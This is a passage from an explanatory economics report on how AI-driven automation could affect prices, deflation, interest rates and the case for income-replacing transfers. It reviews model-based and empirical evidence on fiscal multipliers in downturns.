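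The two papers differ on how automation changes the Phillips curve, and so on how much inflation a given amount of extra spending causes. In Fornaro and Wolf's model the curve gets steeper, because machines do more of the work and the price of using them adjusts freely, while wages are sticky. Lenzu thinks the curve could get flatter or steeper. Better forecasting and scheduling would let firms meet extra orders cheaply, but dependence on scarce chips or rare skills would make each extra order more expensive. Neither paper estimates which effect is larger.

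### When falling prices do harm

Musk expects productivity gains to make prices fall, but most of the commentators Pringle cites predict something milder. Rick Rieder, an investment manager at BlackRock, wrote of "disinflationary growth", in which prices still rise but more slowly. Deflation has a bad reputation because of the 1930s, but its effects depend on why prices are falling.

In the last column of the table, prices are 4.3 percent lower and money wages have not changed, so workers can buy more. A nurse who earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,500 on her mortgage still earns and pays the same amounts, and her shopping costs less. Prices fell because production costs fell, while her income stayed the same, so her debt is no harder to repay.

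If the waiter whose restaurant has lost its customers has his hours cut and his monthly pay drops from $4,000 to $3,000, the same $1,500 mortgage payment takes half of his income instead of three-eighths. A 4.3 percent fall in other prices saves him about $65 a month, far less than the $1,000 he has lost in pay.

The American economist Irving Fisher described in 1933 how this can spread through an economy. People with heavy debts cut their spending and sell what they own to repay, and the selling pushes prices down. Repaying bank loans also shrinks the money supply, because the deposits used for repayment disappear. Lower prices make every dollar still owed worth more in goods, so debtors have to sell again. Fisher estimated that Americans had reduced their debts by about 20 percent between 1929 and early 1933, while the buying power of a dollar had risen by about 75 percent. The real burden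 of the debts therefore grew by 40 percent (0.80 × 1.75 = 1.40).

In the wider historical record, deflation has usually come without depression. In 2004 Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe examined inflation and output in 17 countries over more than a century, which they divided into five-year periods. They counted a period as a deflation if prices fell on average, and as a depression if output did. Between 1929 and 1934 all 16 countries with data had deflation, and eight of them had a depression. Outside those years, 65 of 73 deflations came without a depression, and 21 of 29 depressions came without deflation.

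In a 2015 paper, Claudio Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, studied up to 38 economies over 140 years. They also found only a weak link between falling consumer prices and slow growth, and most of it came from the Great Depression. After the Second World War, output grew about 3.2 percent in years of deflation and 2.7 percent in other years. Falling property prices did much more damage, especially where private debt was high. But the researchers found no sign that high debt had made falling *consumer* prices more harmful, which counts against a broad reading of Fisher's theory.

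These studies show that deflation is often harmless. They cannot show that deflation caused by AI would be harmless, since most postwar deflations were short and shallow, and none came with mass displacement of workers. Automation could cause harmless and harmful deflation at once. The nurse's salary would buy more, but the claims handler would owe the same mortgage without a salary. Replacing her income would solve most of that problem, and a payment fixed in dollars would buy more each year as prices fell.

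Even at the zero interest rates Musk forecasts, borrowing would have a real cost if prices were falling. A firm that borrows at zero percent while prices fall by 3 percent a year repays in dollars that buy 3 percent more, so its real interest rate is about 3 percent. The central bank could not lower that real rate by ordinary means, because its policy rate would already be at the zero lower bound. Musk also suggested that deflation would make the US national debt, then above $38 trillion, "a smaller problem". Lower interest payments would help, but if prices fell as fast as output rose, national income in dollars would not grow, and neither would the tax revenue that services the debt.

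### Cheap software and scarce housing

P in the identity is an average of prices, and few people buy the average basket. AI may make translation, legal drafting and software very cheap while rent and home care cost as much as before. The journalist Timothy Lee, cited in Reason, found in 2023 that AI had already lowered the price of translation and that customers were buying more of it.

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why some services keep getting more expensive as the rest of the economy becomes more productive. His best-known example is a string quartet, which takes four players as long to perform today as when it was written. The players' pay still has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

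Suppose a programmer produces one unit of software an hour and a carer provides one hour of care. Both earn $20 an hour, so a unit of each costs $20. AI then lets the programmer produce ten units an hour, and wages across the economy rise to $30. Care homes have to match that or lose their staff. Software now costs $3 a unit and care costs $30 an hour. A family that used to spend $100 equally on the two can buy the same things for $82.50, but a family that spent $80 of its $100 on care now needs $123. If both families earn wages, they are better off, because their pay has risen by half. But someone who relies on care and lives on a cheque fixed at $100 can afford less than before, even though the average price level may have fallen.

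Cost disease works through rising wages, so AI might weaken it if automation left many people looking for work and some of them became carers. That would keep the price of care down, which would help people who need care but hold down carers' wages. Housing costs would be harder to reduce because, although robots could make building cheaper, they cannot create more land near a city centre, and many cities restrict what can be built there. When users asked Musk how everyone could afford a penthouse, he replied, according to eWeek, that everyone could have one, but cheaper construction would not put every home on a top floor.

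Widerquist thinks that something similar has already happened to the American middle class, which has a few more gadgets than it had fifty years ago but finds it harder to pay for rent, education and medical care. Housing makes up about a third of the US consumer price index, so if housing costs rise by 6 percent, everything else has to become 3 percent cheaper on average to keep the index level. Cheques can therefore cause inflation even when total output rises a lot, unless supply grows in the things recipients buy. People on low incomes spend much of their money on rent, food and energy.

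### What the building boom has done to prices

So far AI has mostly added to demand. Companies building data centres buy chips, copper, electricity and construction work now in the hope of producing much more later. In July, *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026) reported that data-centre spending would probably exceed $700 billion in 2026, and that economists expected it to push up inflation at least until the end of the year. They did not expect a spike as severe as the one in 2021–2023, when inflation peaked at 9.1 percent.

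The pressure is clearest in computer memory. According to The Business Times' *AI boom drives memory chip prices to ‘insane’ levels in US* (2026), memory chips that had sold for $100 six months earlier cost $300 by June. Prices of software and computer accessories rose a record 14.5 percent in the year to May. EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) reported that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 25 percent in the three months to October, and that electricity prices rose 0.9 percent in October alone. Smartphone prices rose that month at the fastest pace on record.

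Not all of this is inflation in the ordinary sense. Carollo and colleagues point out that software may cost more partly because it now includes AI features, so buyers get more for their money. They also expect prices of some data-centre inputs to rise further until producers can expand capacity.

Households spend only a small part of their budgets on computers, so the wider effect depends on whether data centres also raise the cost of labour and other services. In November, Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, called inflation "borderline disturbingly high" and said that the AI boom was indirectly raising service prices and could overheat the economy, according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says*. The boom was also raising output, and Horsley (2026), in *Inflation is still hot, fueled in part by the AI boom*,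 attributes part of the rapid US growth of the summer and early autumn to it.

The data-centre boom's effect on interest rates is smaller than the amount of spending suggests. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Minneapolis Fed, 2026) notes that the five largest data-centre investors spent about $200 billion in 2024 and may approach $1 trillion by 2027, while total private investment in the economy is now about $5.5 trillion. Borrowing on that scale should raise rates, but private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018 because Americans are building fewer homes. High interest rates have held back homebuilding, and data centres have driven up construction costs, making housing, already one of the scarcest goods, even scarcer. In the paper's assessment, the growth in data-centre investment and the decline in homebuilding roughly cancel out for now, and rates would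 come under more pressure if housing recovered.

Fornaro and Wolf's model has a similar first phase. While firms build machines, the natural rate of interest rises because investment adds to total spending. Once the machines are built, the rate falls below its old level because workers receive a smaller share of income and spend less. There is therefore less room for extra public spending during the building phase, when households spending their cheques compete with data centres for electricians and power. Afterwards, the same cheques could help fill a gap in demand.

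Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 2026, has argued that AI can lower inflation by making the economy more efficient, so that it could grow faster without pushing up prices and the Fed could cut interest rates. Levin (2026), in the newspaper column *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls this a long-run bet at a time when AI is clearly adding to inflation. Warsh has become more guarded in office. In August he said that inflation was still too high and that the Fed might have to raise rates (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chair Warsh signals rate hikes may be needed*). In October he still expected AI to create wealth, but said the path might be "very bumpy" (ABC News, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy*).

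By November, many of Fed Chairman Warsh's colleagues wanted to raise rates again. Warsh opened a conference on AI that month by saying it could speed up the generation of ideas and lift growth well above its long-run average. He mentioned possible job losses and a fall in share prices, but not inflation, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, had questioned whether faster growth would mean lower rates. If AI permanently raises productivity growth, he said, firms will want to invest more, and their borrowing could push interest rates up even while inflation falls.

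Lisa Cook, the Fed governor, accepts Warsh's basic point that AI could lower inflation, but she is unsure when it would. American Banker's *Fed's Cook warns against assuming AI will counter inflation* reports that she told a panel in August 2025 that policymakers could not rely on AI to lower inflation within any given period. Her example was a trade policy that raised prices before productivity gains arrived to offset the increase. Government cheques sent out in expectation of future abundance could likewise raise prices before that abundance arrived.

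## How public money replaces lost wages, and how much is needed

Cook warned about timing, but a government also has to spend the right amount. That amount depends on what happens to each dollar after the first person spends it. Economists measure this with the fiscal multiplier, the rise in output per unit of extra public spending or transfers.

### Following the money

Suppose the city pays $100 to people who assess flood damage. Output rises by $100 at once, because the survey is itself a new service. If the assessors spend 60 percent of what they earn, local businesses sell $60 more and pay it out as wages and profits. The people who receive that money spend $36 of it, the next group spends $21.60, and so on. With an MPC of c, the total is

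1 + c + c² + c³ + … = 1 / (1 − c)

An MPC of 0.6 gives a multiplier of 2.5, so the $100 survey raises output by $250.

Taxes and imports drain money from every round. If the government takes 25 percent of each extra dollar of income, the assessors keep $75 and spend $45. If a fifth of that goes on goods made abroad, domestic businesses receive $36. Each round is then 36 percent of the one before, and the total falls to about $156. With a tax rate t and an import share m, the multiplier for a purchase is

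1 / (1 − c(1 − t)(1 − m))

A cheque pays for no new output itself, so it adds to demand only when the recipient spends it, and the recipient's MPC sets the size of the first round of spending. The table shows four uses of $100 with the same tax rate and import share, assuming the cheques are tax-free.

| Use of $100 | First round of domestic spending | Total rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| City buys a flood survey | $100 | $156 |
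| Cheque to the claims handler (MPC 0.9) | $72 | $113 |
| Cheque to an average household (MPC 0.6) | $48 | $75 |
| Cheque to the insurer's shareholder (MPC 0.2) | $16 | $25 |

The table doesn't account for where the government gets the money. If the government taxes the shareholder $100 to pay the handler, the $25 in the last row is lost, and output rises by about $88.

Suppose the government buys $100 of goods and pays for them with a $100 tax on the same kind of people who earn the extra income. Leaving imports aside, output and income rise by $100, a multiplier of exactly one. The tax takes $100, so households have as much to spend as before. Auclert, Rognlie and Straub (2024) show in *The Intertemporal Keynesian Cross* that this textbook result also holds in modern models, whatever households' spending habits, if the central bank keeps the real interest rate steady.

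### When the central bank pushes back

All these estimates assume that interest rates don't change. If public spending pushes up demand, the central bank may raise its rate, or cut it by less than it had planned, a response called monetary offset. Families would then put off buying homes, and firms would put off buying equipment.

If the central bank raises interest rates enough to stop 20 cents of borrowing and spending for every extra dollar of output, the flood survey adds about $119 to output instead of $156. If the bank stops 64 cents, the survey adds $78. If the bank thinks the economy is already at full employment, it will try to prevent any increase in total demand, and the survey will mostly take workers and materials from other projects.

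At the zero lower bound, the central bank doesn't offset the effect of public spending. Suppose an economy needs an interest rate of minus 2 percent to keep everyone at work, but the central bank is stuck at zero. If a spending programme lifts the needed rate to minus 1 percent, the bank still has no reason to raise its rate, so the multiplier works in full. The bank starts to raise its rate only when the needed rate climbs above zero. If people also come to expect higher inflation, the real interest rate falls, which encourages borrowing and adds to the effect. Auclert and colleagues describe their assumption, a constant real rate, as a middle ground between these loose conditions and a central bank that actively fights inflation.

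### Money that people spend over several years

People who save part of a cheque this year may spend it next year, which the simple multiplier ignores. Auclert and colleagues found that Norwegian lottery winners spent, on average, about 51 percent of their winnings within a year and another 18 percent the year after. Spending from the winnings then declined slowly, and by about the fourth year the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero.

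This pattern rules out some popular models. A model with one typical household predicts far too little spending in the first year, because the household spreads a windfall over the rest of its life. Adding a group that spends every dollar immediately corrects the first-year prediction but makes the second-year prediction almost ten times too low. Models in which households differ in wealth, and many hold little ready cash, match spending in both years.

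When a government borrows to make a purchase, the model with savers and immediate spenders predicts a boom, but later taxes cause a slump that cancels it, so the multiplier over the whole period is one. In the models that fit the lottery data, households still have money to spend in later years, and the total multiplier is above one. When Auclert and colleagues add investment, slow-moving prices and a central bank that raises rates when inflation rises, the multiplier falls to about 1.3, both at first and over the whole period. The model with savers and immediate spenders gives about 1.2 at first and 0.5 overall.

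When a government replaces wages every year, delayed spending builds up. If recipients behaved like the lottery winners, an annual cheque of $100 would add $51 to spending in the first year and $69 in the second, when people would be spending from two cheques. A government that based the amount on first-year spending would probably pay too much later. The comparison is rough because people spend a regular income more readily than a surprise, and a claims handler with no wage would probably spend more of her cheque than a lottery winner who still had a job.

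### How large a transfer the example needs

In the slump example, automation raised the capital share from 0.40 to 0.43. Output fell from 100 to 93.0 while potential output rose to 100.6, leaving a gap of 7.6. Suppose the government taxes owners and gives the money to workers, while the capital stock and money wages stay fixed and the central bank holds the real interest rate at 5.5 percent.

Workers in the model spend everything they receive, so a transfer of 1 unit raises output by 1 in the first round. Of that extra unit, 0.57 goes to wages, and workers spend all of it. Owners receive the other 0.43 and spend about 5 percent of it, or 0.02. People therefore spend 0.59 of every extra unit of output again, and the multiplier is

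1 / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 2.4

Dividing the gap of 7.6 by the multiplier of 2.4 gives a transfer of about 3.1 units. Owners' consumption in the model depends on the value of their capital, so the tax does not reduce it directly. If owners cut their spending by 5 cents for each dollar of tax, the multiplier would be 2.3 and the transfer would need to be about 3.3. The figures in the table assume no such cut and are this report's own calculations, using Fornaro and Wolf's parameters.

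| | Before automation | Slump | Slump with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, all spent | 60.0 | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| Transfer to workers, all spent | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Owners' consumption | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.9 |
| Investment | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| Output | 100.0 | 93.0 | 100.6 |
| Owners' income after tax | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.2 |
| Employment (full employment = 100) | 100 | 87 | 100 |

Wages fell by 7 units in the slump, but the government needs to replace less than half of that. Its payment roughly reverses the 3 units of income that automation first moved from wages to profits. Once workers spend again, firms rehire and the rest of the lost income returns as pay. The recovery in sales brings owners slightly more than they pay in tax, so they end up no worse off than in the slump. But no single owner would pay voluntarily, because the extra sales are spread across all owners. Closing the gap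 would still cause the one-off rise in prices calculated earlier.

In the US in 2025, 3.1 percent of output was almost $1 trillion, and the payments would have to continue every year for as long as the labour share stayed low.

A real economy would probably get less from each dollar, because workers save some of their income, pay tax on their wages and buy imports. With the tax rate and import share used for the flood survey, and workers who spend 90 percent of what they keep, the multiplier in the example drops from 2.4 to about 1.1. Closing a gap of 7.6 would then take about 7 units instead of 3. But saving, taxes and imports would also have made the slump shallower, because each lost wage would have cut spending by less. If automation's shift of income were the only cause of the gap, a transfer of about 3 units would still nearly close it. The transfer would need to be larger if something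 else, such as a fall in business investment, had caused part of the gap.

Other differences also reduce the effect. Unemployment benefits already replace some wages, so a new cheque might raise a person's income by less than its face value, and some of the unemployed might not suit the vacancies that the extra spending created. In the surveys that Auclert and colleagues cite, measured multipliers for government purchases are roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Further automation would also make transfers less effective. If labour received only 30 percent of income in the example, each unit transferred would raise output by about 1.5 units, because most of the money spent in shops would go to the owners of machines.

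A central bank could try to close the same gap by cutting interest rates. If capital stayed fixed, it would have to cut the real rate from 5.5 percent to about minus 4.3 percent, by this report's calculation. The cut could be much smaller if firms also invested more. Owners would do the extra spending, and workers would receive only their wages of 57.3.

### Why lower rates may not reach the people who need money

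The rate cut works in the example because it persuades owners to spend more. It does little for a claims handler who has no savings and cannot borrow. *Effective Demand Failures and the Limits of Monetary Stabilization Policy* (Woodford, 2021) models this problem in the setting of the pandemic, when some businesses had to close while others could operate safely. A closed restaurant could not pay its rent, so its landlord might dismiss the maintenance staff and fall behind on property tax. The maintenance staff could then not pay their own rent, and the city might lay off employees. The maintenance work stopped because the landlord had lost rental income, even though public health did not require it to stop.

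Woodford's model has five groups of producers, each selling something different, and almost nobody has cash in reserve. A pandemic closes the first group. If every group normally buys equally from all five, the damage stays small. The first group has no income and stops spending, but the other four keep buying from one another.

The result is very different if each group spends 20 percent of its money on its own products and 80 percent on those of the next group in a circle. The second group loses its main customer and soon cannot buy from the third, which then cannot buy from the fourth. Three groups that could have worked safely stop working, and only the fifth goes on spending.

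A transfer to the first group restores spending along the whole chain. In the circular case, the first group spends a $100 transfer on purchases from the second group. The second group then spends $125 in total, including purchases its members make from each other, and so do the third and fourth. The fifth group already has enough money and saves what it receives. Total spending rises by $475, a multiplier of 4.75. If the government divides the money equally among all five groups, the multiplier is 2.45, because some of the money starts near the end of the chain or goes to the fifth group. Where everyone buys equally from everyone, an equal payment has a multiplier of 0.20, because only the first group is short of cash and it gets a fifth of the money.

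In Woodford's model, an interest rate cut can raise total output as much as the central bank wants, but it raises the wrong spending. In the extreme case, only the fifth group can respond to the cut, and it was already buying the efficient amount. Woodford finds cases in which it is best to leave interest rates unchanged even though output is far too low. He allows that a modest cut can help in other cases, and his model leaves out some ways it could do so, such as by raising the value of assets that people can borrow against.

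He calls the ideal transfer "retrospective insurance". It pays people what they would have insured themselves for if they could have done so before anyone knew which businesses would close. The government can fund it without adding to public debt by taxing people who spent less because they could no longer buy the closed businesses' products. If the disruption is short, the government does not have to target the money carefully, as long as everyone who is short of cash gets enough.

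Automation breaks the chain of spending at a different point. When an insurer replaces its claims handlers with software, people can still buy insurance, but their premiums go to shareholders and software firms instead of wages. The cafés and landlords that relied on the handlers still lose income, so a transfer can help in the same way. But the handlers' jobs do not return after a year. If the losses last, it matters a great deal who receives the money and who pays, so the finding that careful targeting is unnecessary no longer applies.

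### A low multiplier can go with a valuable transfer

Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2020), in *Macroeconomic Implications of COVID-19*, ask whether losing the ability to produce something can reduce demand by more than it reduces supply. It cannot in an economy with one product. If a tenth of workers have to stop working, output falls by what they produced, while their spending falls by at most the income they lost. Demand then exceeds what the remaining workers can supply.

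Demand can fall further in an economy with several products. When restaurants close, some customers buy other things instead, and some save their money until the restaurants reopen. If people are more willing to postpone spending than to switch, businesses that are still open lose sales. This is more likely when laid-off restaurant workers cannot borrow, because they have to buy less from other businesses. Cesa-Bianchi and Ferrero (2021), in *The transmission of Keynesian supply shocks*, find support for such spillovers in US data on output and prices by sector, both during the pandemic and at other times.

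Guerrieri and colleagues find that a government purchase has a multiplier of one and a transfer has a multiplier below one, even though many people badly need money. The laid-off workers have the highest marginal propensities to consume (MPCs), but their workplace is closed, so none of the new spending comes back to them as wages. It goes to people who still have jobs and do not increase their spending. Woodford gets larger multipliers because his longer spending chains contain several groups that are short of cash, and each group spends the money it receives.

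The low multiplier measures only the effect on output, but a transfer also lets a family with no wage buy food and pay rent. Economists often assume, as Fornaro and Wolf do for their workers, that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's spending. Someone who has had to cut spending to a quarter would then value an extra dollar four times as much as before. The best policy in the 2020 model combines closing the unsafe businesses with payments that fully replace the affected workers' income. In the published version, Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2022) write more cautiously that the multiplier "can" be smaller, but still conclude that the insurance benefit of transfers can be greater than usual.

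Only part of this theory applies to automation. Automation makes goods cheaper instead of taking them off the market, so customers have no new reason to postpone spending. But a transfer still has insurance value. A cheque to the handler could be worthwhile even if it created very few jobs, and a government that judged it by the multiplier alone would undervalue it.

### Why demand support matters more after the building boom

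The case for replacing someone's income can be equally strong in any year, but the case for adding to total demand depends on the natural rate of interest, the real rate that keeps everyone employed. That rate rises during the building boom and falls afterwards. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, it starts at 5.5 percent and, by this report's calculation, settles at about 4.7 percent.

These rates are returns on machinery. Investors accept a lower return on bonds because bonds are easier to sell, and the central bank's rate is much closer to the bond return. When Fornaro and Wolf include this difference, the return on bonds starts at 0.5 percent. The same fall lowers the bond rate needed for full employment to about minus 0.4 percent, but they assume that the central bank cannot set its rate below zero. The economy therefore enters a liquidity trap, in which the rate is as low as it can go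 and spending is still too weak.

A missing interest rate cut of only 0.4 percentage points does lasting damage in the model. Output settles about 2 percent above its starting level, compared with 10 percent if the central bank could cut rates below zero, and employment is about 6 percent below full employment. Firms that expect fewer customers build fewer machines, which reduces what the economy can produce even at full employment.

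Public support lowers investment during the boom and raises it in the trap. Fornaro and Wolf show this for subsidies to employers, and the reasoning also applies to cheques. During the boom, the economy is at full employment, so when workers consume more, the central bank raises its interest rate and firms invest less. Firms are then slower to build the machines that would later bring prices back down. In the trap, the central bank does not raise its rate, and firms invest more because they expect more sales.

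The second effect can be very large on paper. By this report's calculation, a permanent transfer from owners to workers of about 0.6 percent of initial output would restore full employment in the trap and raise output to almost 9 percent above its starting level. This transfer is a fifth the size of the one in the earlier example, mostly because firms can now add machines and partly because interest rates are already lower. Each dollar transferred would raise output by about eleven dollars, a gain no government should count on. The calculation describes where the economy eventually settles and assumes that firms are certain the payments will never stop.

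A handler who loses her job during the boom still needs an income. The government can pay her without adding much to total demand if it raises the money from people who would otherwise have spent it.

The order of the two phases is also uncertain. Fornaro and Wolf note that if firms find it costly to expand investment quickly, the natural rate may fall from the start, so supporting demand would be useful much earlier. The simulation also assumes a single wave of automation, half of it complete within a year. If AI kept improving and firms kept investing, the boom could last much longer, and the central bank would have room to offset public spending throughout.

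## What studies find about multipliers in downturns

The models in the previous section give multipliers from 0.2 to about 11, depending on who receives the money, how the central bank reacts and whether firms can add machines. Economists have also estimated multipliers from actual wars, recessions and stimulus programmes. Most of their estimates for the United States as a whole are below one. Estimates above one come mostly from comparisons between regions, and from periods when demand was weak or interest rates were close to zero.

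### Why the multiplier is hard to measure

Governments spend more on benefits and public works when the economy is weak, so a simple comparison of good and bad years can make it look as if public spending causes recessions. The error can be large. *Fiscal Stimulus in a Monetary Union* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2014) studies military contracts across US states. Politicians may steer these contracts towards struggling places, and a plain comparison of changes in contracts with changes in output gives a multiplier of 0.16. Using only the changes in contracts that followed from national military build-ups and cutbacks gives 1.43.

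Taxes and interest rates often change along with spending, so researchers may attribute the effects of those changes to spending. Firms also respond before the spending is recorded. A shipyard hires as soon as it wins an order, perhaps a year before the navy takes delivery, so researchers who date the spending from delivery miss the early rise in output. Parker (2011), in *On Measuring the Effects of Fiscal Policy in Recessions*, adds that most methods estimate a single multiplier, presumably an average over good and bad times, while a government planning a stimulus needs the one for recessions.

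*Government Spending Multipliers in Good Times and in Bad* (Ramey and Zubairy, 2018) describes an ideal experiment in which the International Monetary Fund would change public spending at random across countries. Since nobody can do that, researchers look for spending that changed for reasons unrelated to the economy, and wars are the best source. Ramey and Zubairy used historical records to estimate how much each political or military event changed expected military spending. Their first large estimated change for the First World War is in the spring of 1917, when the United States declared war.

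Olivier Blanchard and Roberto Perotti proposed a different method in 2002. They assumed that a government cannot react to the economy within the same three months, and treated any spending change that past data could not explain as a surprise. The method's weakness is that firms may have expected the change. Other researchers compare regions that received different amounts, or build a model economy and calculate its multiplier. Model results depend heavily on the assumptions. Nakamura and Steinsson note that simple models in which prices adjust freely usually give a multiplier below 0.5, while models with sticky prices can give one above 2 if the central bank does not raise interest rates.

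### Whether recessions raise the multiplier

Auerbach and Gorodnichenko (2012), in *Measuring the Output Responses to Fiscal Policy*, found much larger multipliers in recessions. They fitted a statistical model with separate relationships for recessions and expansions. An extra dollar of spending initially raised output by about 50 cents in both, but over five years the multiplier in recessions reached 2.24. In a follow-up paper, they again found that government purchases raised output more in recessions.

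Ramey and Zubairy disagree, based on quarterly US data from 1889 to 2015, a period that includes two world wars, the Great Depression and two long spells of interest rates near zero. They counted the economy as slack when unemployment was above 6.5 percent. They calculated the multiplier by dividing the total extra output over two or four years by the total extra spending over the same period.

| Source of the surprise in spending | Unemployment above 6.5% | Unemployment below 6.5% |
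|---|---|---|
| Military news, over two years | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Military news, over four years | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blanchard–Perotti method, over two years | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Blanchard–Perotti method, over four years | 0.77 | 0.35 |

The multiplier estimated from military news is the same in slack periods as in normal times. Output responds more strongly to the news when unemployment is high, but government spending also rises by more, so the ratio of the two stays the same. With the Blanchard–Perotti method, the multiplier is about twice as large in slack periods, because it is so low the rest of the time. Leaving out the Second World War, when rationing kept people from buying many goods, raises the slack multipliers to around one, and to 1.6 in one case. But the remaining data are too few to distinguish these from the multipliers for normal times.

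Ramey and Zubairy trace most of the gap between the two results to an assumption about how long recessions last. Auerbach and Gorodnichenko calculated the effects of spending as though a recession would continue for five years, but recessions by their own definition last 3.3 quarters on average. Output usually speeds up as a recession ends, so a model fitted to recession quarters predicts faster growth in the next few quarters than in the current one. Applying that prediction for 20 quarters in a row makes output appear to keep climbing long after government spending has stopped rising. When Ramey and Zubairy allowed the economy to leave the recession, the same estimated relationships gave a multiplier of about one. A more direct method, applied to the same data, gave 0.84, but almost any change to the set-up turned the recession multiplier negative.

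The two teams also define bad times differently. Auerbach and Gorodnichenko use slow growth, while Ramey and Zubairy use high unemployment, which can last for years after output has begun to recover. Only half of the quarters in official recessions had high unemployment. Unemployment is the better measure of whether there are idle people to hire.

Later work has narrowed the dispute. In *New evidence on state-dependent fiscal multipliers*, Renzi (2025) reanalyzed Ramey and Zubairy's data, letting the multiplier vary smoothly over the business cycle instead of sorting quarters into two groups. The estimated multiplier ranged from near zero in expansions to slightly below one in downturns. These estimates are consistent with a larger multiplier in downturns, but not with $100 of spending reliably adding $200 to output. Valerie Ramey's 2019 survey of a decade of research found that most estimates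 of the average spending multiplier fall between 0.6 and 1.

Near-zero interest rates, which remove monetary offset, might matter more than unemployment. Ramey and Zubairy found little sign of this over the whole period, with two-year multipliers of 0.77 when rates were near zero and 0.63 otherwise. Excluding the Second World War raises the multiplier at near-zero rates to 1.40, but over four years it is about one, and one of their two statistical tests shows no reliable difference from normal times. The United States had only two periods of near-zero rates in 126 years, so the result depends heavily on how one treats the war.

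Ramey and Zubairy accept the common view that military spending in the Second World War helped end the Great Depression, but they attribute this to the enormous amount spent, which is consistent with a multiplier of 0.6. The economy had much less slack when the United States joined the First World War, with unemployment already below 6 percent. The armed forces grew from 0.4 percent of the labour force in 1916 to 9.9 percent at the end of 1918. Government spending reached a third of GDP, and private spending tended to fall as government spending rose, although the government imposed no compulsory rationing.

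Ending a spending programme may reduce output by more than starting it raised output. In 2022 Regis Barnichon, Davide Debortoli and Christian Matthes estimated multipliers of 0.3 to 0.8 for increases in US government spending and 1.4 for cuts. If they are right, a temporary programme lowers output overall, because every $100 adds at most $80 when the spending starts and takes away $140 when it stops.

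Ben Zeev, Ramey and Zubairy (2023), in *Do Government Spending Multipliers Depend on the Sign of the Shock?*, used the long historical data to test whether spending increases and cuts have different multipliers, and found no difference. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers classify quarters with no military news, which make up 78 percent of the record. Only 6.5 percent of quarters had news of cuts. Barnichon and his colleagues grouped the quarters without news with the increases, while Ben Zeev and colleagues grouped them with the cuts, which gave more precise estimates. Ben Zeev and colleagues also point out that government spending returned to its pre-war share of the economy within a year of each world war, and that the recessions that followed were short and shallow. The evidence for asymmetry is weak, but the record has so few cuts that researchers could easily miss a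 moderate difference.

### What regions can show about a country

Comparing regions gives researchers many more cases than studying one country over time. Changes in US military spending affect some states far more than others. As the Vietnam War wound down between 1966 and 1971, military contracts fell by about 2.5 percent of output in California and about 1 percent in Illinois. Nakamura and Steinsson assume that the United States does not go to war because California is doing worse than Illinois, so they treat the difference in contracts as unrelated to the states' economies. Using data for 1966 to 2006, they found that an extra dollar of military spending per person in one state, relative to others, raised relative output by $1.43 over two years, or $1.85 for groups of neighbouring states. Employment also rose, and consumer prices did not change measurably.

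These multipliers are larger than most national ones, mainly because the Federal Reserve cannot raise interest rates in California alone. Taxpayers in every state also share the cost of the contracts. Nakamura and Steinsson therefore see no conflict between their estimate and a much lower national multiplier in normal times, when the Federal Reserve reacts to higher demand. A state resembles a small country with a fixed exchange rate, and they cite a study of 44 countries that found a multiplier of 1.5 under fixed rates and a much lower one under floating rates.

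The result for prices needs the same caution, because the method compares states within the same year and so removes any rise in prices that all states share. If military spending had pushed up inflation everywhere by one percentage point, the estimate would still be zero. It shows that prices did not rise faster in the states with the new contracts than elsewhere. This is modest evidence against local bottlenecks, but we can learn little from it about how a nationwide programme would affect inflation.

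Chodorow-Reich (2017), in *Geographic Cross-Sectional Fiscal Spending Multipliers*, examines what regional figures imply for a whole country by reanalysing the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the 2009 stimulus. The government distributed some of the money by formulas that had little to do with how badly the recession had hit each state, such as how much the state had previously spent on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. He compared states that received more through these formulas with states that received less. An extra $100,000 produced about two job-years (a job-year is one job lasting one year), at a cost of about $50,000 each, with a plausible range of $27,500 to $73,250. The output multiplier was about 1.8. Chodorow-Reich worked for the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 2009 and 2010, but other studies of the same act found similar results, averaging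 2.1 job-years per $100,000 on comparable terms.

He then argues that 1.8 is roughly the minimum multiplier for a national programme paid for by borrowing, if the central bank keeps interest rates near zero. Much of the extra spending in a state goes to its neighbours but stays within the country, so the local estimate understates the national effect. People moving in for work could push a local estimate up, but few would move for a programme that lasts two years. Money from federal taxpayers also makes residents a little richer, which raises the estimate slightly when the aid is temporary. Weighing these effects, he puts the national multiplier in such conditions at 1.7 or more. Ramey and Zubairy found a fairly close figure of 1.4 near zero interest rates when they excluded the Second World War. The argument does not apply when the central bank is free to raise rates.

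Many of the regional studies that Chodorow-Reich reviews find larger effects where there is more slack. Another study in the review found that public spending fell in Italian provinces where the authorities had removed city councillors over Mafia infiltration, and that output fell by about 1.55 euros for each euro cut. That is close to the American estimate, which averages over build-ups and cutbacks, so it does not support the idea that cuts have much larger effects than increases.

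### Why the cause of the downturn matters

Unemployment was high in both 1975 and 2009, but for different reasons. Oil had become much more expensive before 1975, while a financial crisis before 2009 had led people to cut spending and banks to cut lending. An average multiplier for the two periods could hide a large difference between them.

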